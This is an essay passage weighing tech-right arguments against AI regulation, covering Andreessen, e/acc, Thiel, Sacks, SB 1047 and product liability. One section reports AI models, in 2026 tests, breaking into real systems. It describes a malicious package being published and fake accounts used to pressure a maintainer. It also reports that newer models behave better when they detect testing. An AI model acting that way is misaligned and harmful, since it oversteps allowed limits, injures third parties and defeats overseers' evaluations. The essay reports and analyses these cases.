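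Some people who disagreed with Andreessen still liked the technology. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from Point Nine, another venture firm, began by agreeing "100%" with his account of AI's benefits.

### The danger Andreessen accepts

Andreessen conceded that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He did not think a ban could prevent this, because AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses. Stopping its spread, he argued, would take a world government that watched every computer. He proposed instead that governments enforce existing laws, which already prohibit hacking the Pentagon and making bioweapons, and use AI for defence.

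Defensive AI is a sensible idea that most safety researchers support, but how well it works probably depends on the threat. A company that finds a flaw in its software can send a fix to all its customers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, even if AI designs it in an afternoon. Criminal law has a similar weakness, because prosecuting someone after an engineered pandemic would do little to limit the harm. Andreessen saw this problem, so he wanted to prevent such crimes as well as punish them.

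He accepts that a model might help someone make a bioweapon, which makes it hard to justify not checking for that risk. His concession is compatible with a good deal of government testing. He rejects new rules on developers mainly for other reasons, including his suspicion that large companies want regulation to keep out competitors.

### Deaths from delay

In October 2023 Andreessen published a much grander statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) describes its 5,221 words as mostly about his faith in technology and his dislike of regulation. He listed "existential risk" as one of the names for a "mass demoralization campaign", 404 Media reported. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that a death AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". The firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January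 2026, when it reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

A writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The first question slightly understates the case against a slowdown. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so it would not have affected software that reads cancer scans. But general models can help with medical research too, so slowing them down would probably lead to some preventable deaths.

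Some rough arithmetic helps with the second question. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI, once it exists, would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 600,000 lives. Suppose also that the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by some amount, *p*, because people use the time to make AI safer. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 billion × *p* lives on average. The costs and benefits are equal when

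*p* = 600,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075,

which is about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the break-even figure rises to about 1 in 270. Either way, a fairly small reduction in the risk would justify the year, even without counting future generations.

However, *p* is the amount by which delay reduces the risk, which may be much smaller than the risk itself. Somebody could believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and still think a pause would achieve nothing, because other countries would carry on or researchers would have no new systems to study. Accelerationists could therefore argue that waiting does not make anyone safer, which is a better argument than the one about murder.

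### Effective accelerationism

Accelerationism is the view that AI should develop as fast as possible because delay does more harm than it prevents. Its online form, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began in May 2022 with posts by someone using the name Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, and it soon attracted Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator. The New Atlantis mentions an informal Twitter poll in which the movement's followers split about evenly between left and right.

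In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) try to derive the philosophy from physics. They start from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. They argue that life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism, which they regard as a form of intelligence, does it on the scale of a civilisation. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

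This is a poor argument for any policy, because even if the universe tends toward some outcome, it does not follow that people should want it. One commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe would like her nutrients back. Thermodynamics also gives only the direction in which a process tends to run, not how quickly it is safe to run it.

They also argue for competition on the grounds that society is too complicated for officials to predict the effects of their rules, so it is better to let many people try different things and keep what works. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members differ more. A regulator who makes everyone do the same thing removes the differences that selection needs. To illustrate the theorem with businesses, suppose half of an industry,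 by size, grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half does not grow. The average growth rate starts at 5 per cent, but the growing half becomes a larger share of the industry, so after a year the average has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. If every firm grew at 5 per cent, the average would stay at 5 per cent.

For most products this is a good argument, and it supports the e/acc claim that people learn safety by building. Engineers made aircraft safer by investigating crashes. But this method requires survivors who can learn from the mistakes, as a bankrupt company's rivals do, and an extinction would leave none. The central disagreement is therefore whether there will be survivable warnings before AI can do irreversible harm. Accelerationists generally expect such warnings, but neither Fisher's theorem nor the history of aviation can establish that they will come.

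The founders say they want safe AI. Bayeslord has written that "reliability engineering is valuable work" and that he objects to letting fear guide the technology. But in their *Notes* they also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and thinks that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Someone with that view could accept much of what Yudkowsky predicts and be much less troubled by it than he is. Andreessen does not go nearly so far, since his 2023 essay is about AI making humans smarter.

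### Thiel's fear of the remedy

In February 2024, Thiel told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the *Political Theology* episode of Conversations with Tyler, that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". But he wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks, and found it "at least as scary as the others".

Thiel developed the idea in religious language in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that in this century the Antichrist, the deceiver who comes before the end of the world in Christian tradition, would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He said this figure would talk about Armageddon non-stop and win power by promising peace and safety. He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg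 as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Thiel had once funded one of them, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer That He Funded*.

Thiel and a co-author, Sam Wolfe, have since made the argument in print. Their second essay for the religious journal *First Things*, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appears in the Aug/Sept 2026 issue. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses the dangers of AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify ever wider authority, helped by well-meaning activists who do not know what they are building.

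A secular reader can restate the argument in four steps:

1. People who fear a catastrophe from AI want to stop or slow its development.
2. Stopping it in one country is useless, so they will need to stop it everywhere.
3. A body strong enough to do that could also crush dissent everywhere, and nobody could escape to another country.
4. Meanwhile technological progress would stall, and people would fight over what already exists.

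The second step is strong when the policy is a complete ban, for the reason Andreessen gave about watching every computer, but much weaker for milder policies. Biden's reporting rules, for example, needed no world government. Even for nuclear weapons, states have relied since 1970 on a treaty and international inspectors while remaining separate states. The inspectors have not always succeeded, as when North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, but the failures came from too little central power, whereas Thiel worries about too much.

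Thiel could reply, with historical support, that powers claimed in an emergency tend to grow. His point about stagnation is also reasonable, since fear probably did hold back nuclear power. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic reading hosted on the blog of his Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, highlights Thiel's remark that world government is people's default answer to all these risks.

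But exclusive control of very capable AI could also lead to tyranny, because it could let a government or company watch and manage people more easily than any past regime. The columnist Ross Douthat made a similar point to Thiel, suggesting that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance software useful.

Lichtenberg objects that the theory describes everybody who might constrain Thiel's investments. He accepts that the theology may be sincere, but thinks it prevents debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a safety rule in good faith with a servant of the Antichrist. The second objection seems stronger, because Thiel's secular argument depends on weighing one danger against another. That requires asking how likely each is, and his religious version makes that question harder to discuss.

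### Sacks's verdict of August 2025

Sacks's argument matters most for policy because he made it while he was Trump's AI adviser. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that competing models were spreading power. Cowen reprinted the whole statement in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) and agreed that GPT-5, which he liked, was evidence against the extreme scenarios.

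According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off". The leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He gave several reasons for thinking that the opposite was happening:

- The leading models had similar scores on standard tests.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off.
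- Models were specialising, in coding or mathematics for example, instead of one model becoming all-knowing.
- Open-weight models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost.
- AI still could not set its own objectives. People had to prompt it heavily and check its work.

He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five major American companies competing. He thought the most likely dystopia was a partnership between the state and a dominant company to censor and control people, which is harder to arrange when there are several strong companies. He also said twice that things could change, though his headline claim is less cautious.

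The first two reasons have held up well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The previous record was 169. Epoch, a research group, had found in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain is roughly four months of normal progress. The lead lasted about a week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted on 19 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on that index and was only three points behind on another. Some uncertainty remains because Axios reported that month that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and nobody outside the companies can say how close those models are to each other.

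But close competition is weaker evidence against a takeoff than Sacks supposed. If AI speeds up research at every leading company, their models' scores will all rise quickly and stay close together. Competition would look as healthy as it did in August 2025 even as the technology became harder to control. And the absence of a takeoff by 2025 is little evidence against forecasts of one in 2027 or 2030.

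Capabilities have in fact risen quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that professional forecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. Todd had predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

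AI also does more of the work of improving AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. This is not the runaway loop that Sacks described, since people still choose the tasks and the agents fail at more than half of them. However, someone worried about such a loop would watch for this kind of doubling.

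That also makes his remark about heavy prompting and constant checking outdated. His point that people set the objectives was stronger. Specialisation was always a weak reason, because being unusually good at coding could itself make a model dangerous.

More seriously, Sacks answered only the fear of a single runaway model, but several companies could each build systems that they cannot control. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan's hope for a balance of power between different combinations of humans and AI. Such a balance would help against one rogue system or one would-be dictator. It would help less if all the companies' models had the same fault, and competition gives each company a reason not to stop and fix the fault.

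### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several companies found what looks like a shared fault. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

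CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google also confirmed that its models had got into real companies, and The Indian Express put the number at three (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

The most troubling case came from the British government's AI Security Institute. During one of its tests in July, the same Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it with internet access, reported that no harm resulted. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a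 real, unrelated person. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

Someone who agrees with Andreessen can point out that in these incidents testers gave the models their tasks, and people switched off the safeguards and misconfigured the computers. The models' actions also fall far short of an attempt to take over the world. All of this is correct, and it should make people cautious about citing the incidents as proof of coming extinction.

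It does not save the category-error argument, though. The models were not alive, and they needed no desire to harm anyone to break into someone else's computer, because doing so was a way to carry out their task. Sacks's point that AI cannot set its own objectives is true here, since people set them, but it offers little reassurance when the trouble came from how the models pursued those objectives. The replay also weakens the most natural excuse for the British case, that the model thought no real people were involved.

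Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, which offers some support for the accelerationist view that developers learn to make AI safer by building it. But they also more often produced statements that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently elsewhere, so the improvement is hard to measure.

The argument intensified in September. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces this to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called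 for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the technology. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" and that making AI safe was up to its developers, while Trump called the fears a hoax.

Some people outside the tech right also think the talk of extinction has gone too far. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks AI is already doing harm and that "end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom. Their scepticism is evidence that people can doubt the extinction forecasts without owning shares in AI companies. But Marcus and Franzen both see other serious dangers, and doubting extinction is no reason to ignore them. Marcus also defended Coxon against people, apparently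 on the right, who spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative on no real evidence.

### Disagreement inside the coalition

The tech right has never agreed on whether to treat AI as an existential risk. Hanania noticed in 2023 that some of its members think the argument about AI doom is a good one, and Thiel's remarks to Cowen put him at least partly in that group.

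Elon Musk is the clearest case of someone on the tech right who does treat AI as an existential risk. In 2014 he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and he helped found OpenAI the following year partly because he did not trust Google to develop AI safely. He has since put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 20 per cent, in the same range as Hubinger's estimate. His support for the 2023 pause letter and for California's safety bill was consistent with what he had said for a decade.

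Musk's business conduct is harder to reconcile with his view that AI might kill everyone. In July 2023, four months after signing the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, he announced his own AI company, xAI. He has argued that AI is coming whatever he does and that he would rather take part than watch. Andreessen's firm invested in xAI in 2024, so he and Musk have both put money into the same company, even though Andreessen considers Musk's fear a category error.

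## Their case against regulating developers in advance

Someone can share Musk's fear of AI and still oppose safety rules for the companies that build it. The rules might protect large companies from small ones, discourage people from publishing models, or target the wrong thing. These objections are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on Andreessen's view that AI cannot turn on people. They apply to any duty a developer must meet before its model has hurt anyone, from filing a report to getting government permission to release it.

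### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The tech right's favourite account of how it happens comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. When Yandle took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976, he expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was also surprised that businesses did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

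Yandle illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because every legal seller has to close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and the bootleggers profit from it, without the two groups ever having to meet. Regulators are content too, because a simple ban is easy to administer.

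Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay for a16z. In his account, sincere people alarm the public about a danger until politicians feel they must act. Large companies then shape the new rules to suit themselves and end up with fewer competitors. He argued that this happens "even when the Baptists are right" about the danger.

The argument depends on fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's money. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $2 million a year in lawyers and paperwork. A startup with $20 million in cash would spend a tenth of it on compliance in the first year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of that revenue, which would be worth it to the company if the rule kept even one serious rival out of the market.

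Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He pointed out that the same banks are now much larger. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the act existed, which weakens this evidence. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, thought experts would quibble with the details but that many shared Andreessen's broad view of the law.

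Andreessen had better grounds in AI itself for suspecting that big companies wanted regulation to protect them from competition. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, and OpenAI would have been among the companies best able to get a licence. Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies "want a government-protected cartel" and were also lobbying for protection against open-source software. When Confino asked Andreessen's firm which companies he meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples.

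Yandle's model can help show who might gain from a rule, but not that the rule is bad. A Sunday closing law could both reduce drunk driving and enrich bootleggers. Yandle called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Anyone using it against an AI law still has to look at whom that law would burden.

### The objections to Biden's 2023 order

Within days of Biden's executive order, Andreessen, Horowitz and a group of other investors, founders and researchers wrote to him, warning that its definition of a dual-use foundation model was broad enough to cover small companies and open-source developers. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which it said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

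The definition was broad, because many open-weight models already had tens of billions of parameters. But the reporting thresholds excluded nearly all startups, so the letter was mainly a warning about what might come later.

Capture is a poor explanation of the order. A few hundred hours of form-filling a year would not protect OpenAI from anybody.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California came much closer than Washington to regulating developers in advance. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

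- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices;
- a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that cost more than $10 million.

From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

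According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to protect a covered model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely, before training it. The developer also had to write a detailed safety plan covering its tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. It had to publish the plan, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

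The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

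SB 1047 went well beyond Biden's reporting rules but stopped short of licensing, since no official had to approve a model. The developer decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law.

### The fight over the bill

a16z campaigned hard against SB 1047, and so did the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk supported it too, although it would probably have applied to his own company, xAI.

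Three of the largest developers lobbied against the bill, which they would probably not have done if it had favored them as the capture theory claims. A defender could answer that OpenAI preferred federal regulation, which it might have found easier to shape, or that Anthropic was the developer that stood to profit from the bill. But Anthropic at first asked for substantial changes, and after lawmakers made some of them, it said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

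Between the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), lawmakers dropped a new Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications and could have charged them fees. They also replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance. Some changes made the bill stricter, such as moving the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026.

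Both houses passed the final version of the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted his concern about which models the bill covered. Newsom argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a risky setting.

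Newsom and the investors both opposed the bill, but for nearly opposite reasons. The investors feared that it would cover too many companies, while Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous models, so moving the threshold could not satisfy both.

### Whether a startup could reach the thresholds

A company with $20 million could not have trained a model above SB 1047's main threshold, because it could not spend $100 million on computing. The claim that the bill would have placed its duties directly on small startups is wrong about the final version.

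If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then fine-tuning a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, more than the $20 million this company has. The price of computing would have to fall by a third before the company could afford that many operations, and it would then have to spend everything it had on modifying somebody else's model.

The claim was more reasonable about the early drafts. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed had no $100 million minimum, and it also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. A small company that matched that performance at low cost might have had the same duties as Google.

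Opponents also argued that the thresholds would become outdated. Cheaper computing makes 10^26 operations affordable to more companies every year, though the $100 million minimum would still have excluded anyone who spent less. The larger problem is that startups have become much richer. Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, raised about €385 million in December 2023, eight months after it was founded, in a round that a16z led. A company like that, with far fewer lawyers than Google, could plausibly have crossed the main threshold within a few years.

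### The threat to open-weight models

The opponents' best argument was that regulating the developers of large models could hurt startups that never train one. Many of these startups download and adapt an open-weight model that Meta or another company has already paid to train. If the law makes publishing a model risky for Meta, Meta may stop, and the startups will lose their free starting point even though the law doesn't apply to them.

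SB 1047 did increase the risk. It required the developer's safety plan to address what other people might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards. The developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A company that publishes a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it sold access to the model on its own computers. It would therefore have had to satisfy itself before release that no likely modification created an unreasonable risk.

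Wiener's side had limited the problem. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model on a stranger's laptop. Anyone who fine-tuned a model above the second threshold became its developer and took on the duties. Read literally, the final text counted smaller fine-tunes as derivatives only if they cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting mistake, but it would have made the law milder.

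Even so, the objection has force, because "unreasonable risk" is a flexible standard and a company's lawyers might well have advised it not to publish a model. That would be a real loss if the model was free and helped people write software, but the law is meant to discourage the publication of a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen. Andreessen told the podcast that a ban on open-source AI would be an attack on free speech, since it would stop people from putting code on the internet. SB 1047 did not contain a ban, and his argument doesn't help much in deciding what a company should check before publishing something dangerous.

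### The comparison with nuclear power

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls the West's failure to build more nuclear power stations perhaps its most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back from a new activity until they have good evidence that it is safe. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country now has fewer than 100 working reactors.

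Nuclear regulation is the tech right's strongest historical example. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, mostly through air pollution. A regulator who approves a bad reactor will face an inquiry, but nobody holds a regulator responsible for deaths from a coal plant that stayed open because a reactor was rejected. An AI regulator would probably have the same bias towards saying no.

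Andreessen's history is weaker than his point. He says people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, but it is usually traced to West German environmental law of the 1970s, in which air pollution was a major concern. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also held back American nuclear construction, so regulation cannot explain all of the shortfall.

Slow Boring, the newsletter of the political writer Matthew Yglesias, accepts that anti-nuclear activists greatly exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power. But it notes that some dangers were real, and that having too much regulation does not mean the best amount is none. Nuclear waste, for example, still has to be stored safely.

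American nuclear companies need a licence before they can operate a reactor, and their delays and expense come largely from getting and keeping it. The nuclear comparison is therefore a good reason to worry about an agency that must approve every AI model, but it has little bearing on a rule that makes a company publish its safety plan.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Many opponents of SB 1047 wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI. The same model can write a birthday poem, summarise a court case or draft a fraudulent email, and its developer cannot foresee every use. If the government regulated uses, a hospital using AI for diagnosis would follow medical rules, a bank would follow lending rules, and a fraudster would go to prison. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that SB 1047 would instead apply to all large models regardless of potential harm.

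For ordinary harms, it is usually better to regulate how a model is used than to regulate its developer in advance. Hospitals and banks know their own patients and borrowers, so they are well placed to notice when a model makes bad decisions. Andreessen's view that existing law already covers most misuse is also reasonable for these harms.

Regulating only the users of AI works less well when the dangerous feature is in the model itself. A hospital cannot inspect Anthropic's training data or retrain the model, and someone planning a biological attack will not follow the rules for users. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests, so a rule that applied only to customers would have taken effect too late.

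### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks directed the argument about capture at Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made" and warning that its makers did not fully understand it. A day later, Sacks replied on X, where he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

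According to The Decoder, Clark said Anthropic was closely aligned with the administration in many areas and stated its disagreements factually. He found it "very bizarre" that others were not doing the same. The quarrel seems to have been about SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. This milder successor to SB 1047 requires transparency from frontier developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. Clark said it did so only because Congress had failed to act.

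Amodei answered at greater length the following week. He pointed out that SB 53 placed its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for the state laws. Gizmodo found little evidence that the company was single-handedly behind them.

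The dispute resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) traces this to the investor Gavin Baker, who said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself, and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

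Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians oversimplify when they think all regulation slows technology and helps incumbents, and so do the many other people who think it restrains corporations. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually through exemptions based on revenue or training cost. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive, and argued that open-weight models only partly solve this, since people still need computers to run them.

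Sacks answered that any regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing and approval while China, with no such constraints, moved ahead. He also wrote that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side believes "it is too powerful to centralize".

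Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates sandwich shops more heavily than the federal government regulates Anthropic, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that large chains probably comply more easily but thought the public was better off with food safety rules. His comparison answers the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about queues, because a restaurant doesn't have to wait for an inspector every time it changes the menu, while an AI company might have to wait every time it has a new model.

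### Sincerity and self-interest

Amodei held his views before they could make him money, which is some evidence, though not proof, that his concern is sincere rather than a business strategy. He co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Albergotti (2025), who has long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it".

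The design of the rules a company supports is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. A company seeking protection from startups would want fixed costs for everyone, with no exemption for startups. The revenue threshold in SB 53 therefore counts in Anthropic's favour. So does the fact that supporting the law drew a public attack from the White House.

Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps on its own computers, so it would gain from strict limits on open-weight rivals even if every small American company were exempt. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. The company can also profit from concerns that its staff sincerely hold. Albergotti describes criticism from Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who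 accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks the company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI.

The same tests apply to the investors who oppose regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, treats Yandle's pattern as universal and applies it to deregulation as well. In that case the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that faster technology saves lives, and the bootleggers are owners of companies that would otherwise have to pay for testing or give up a profitable release. Andreessen fits both descriptions. He appears to believe what he writes, but his firm had invested in Mistral and xAI, and he sat on the board of Meta, which SB 1047 would very likely have covered.

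Some of the evidence suggests that Sacks acts on principle. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model, after a similar directive had made Anthropic suspend access to its latest models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks publicly warned against abandoning Trump's original pro-innovation strategy. He was defending the freedom of two companies he often criticised, against an administration he still advised.

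Self-interest is therefore common on both sides, and the charge of regulatory capture applies to the investors about as well as to Anthropic. It is more useful to ask whether a particular rule would help incumbents keep out competitors. A federal licensing agency could easily do that, but Biden's reporting rules and SB 53 look poorly suited to it.

### Product liability as the alternative

By September 2026 Sacks had a more definite answer to what should discipline developers, namely product liability. That month Amodei called for companies to slow down together and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so they could discuss how. Altman and Musk supported him. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending they needed the waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also told them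 to stop asking for an approval process "that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Josh Marshall, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Talking Points Memo, 2026).

His suspicion of the waiver is understandable, because antitrust law normally forbids leading companies from agreeing to limit what they sell. But the same law makes his advice harder to follow, since rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. That is probably truer of sharing test results than of agreeing to delay a product.

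Sacks gave Bloomberg an interview, which 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) relayed in Chinese. He agreed with Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should face lawsuits if they release unsafe products. He called the industry a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic, though in August 2025 he had celebrated competition among five American companies. He would also accept narrow transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

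Under product liability law, a person injured by a product can sue the company but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A company that expects to pay for such injuries has a reason to make its product safer before selling it. No agency has to predict which models will be dangerous, developers don't have to wait for approval to release a model, and a startup with a harmless product pays very little. Marshall, who does not admire Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue, because he thinks technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs of their products.

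American courts are still deciding how far this applies to AI. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths or other harms. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. New European Union rules apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so victims will not have to prove that the company was careless. Constantin presents this as Europe choosing the policy Sacks wants, but the EU also regulates developers directly through its AI Act.

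Liability is poor at deterring very large harms. A company cannot pay more than it has, so its owners have little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that it is one of the main reasons to regulate some dangers in advance, along with the chance that an injurer will never be sued.

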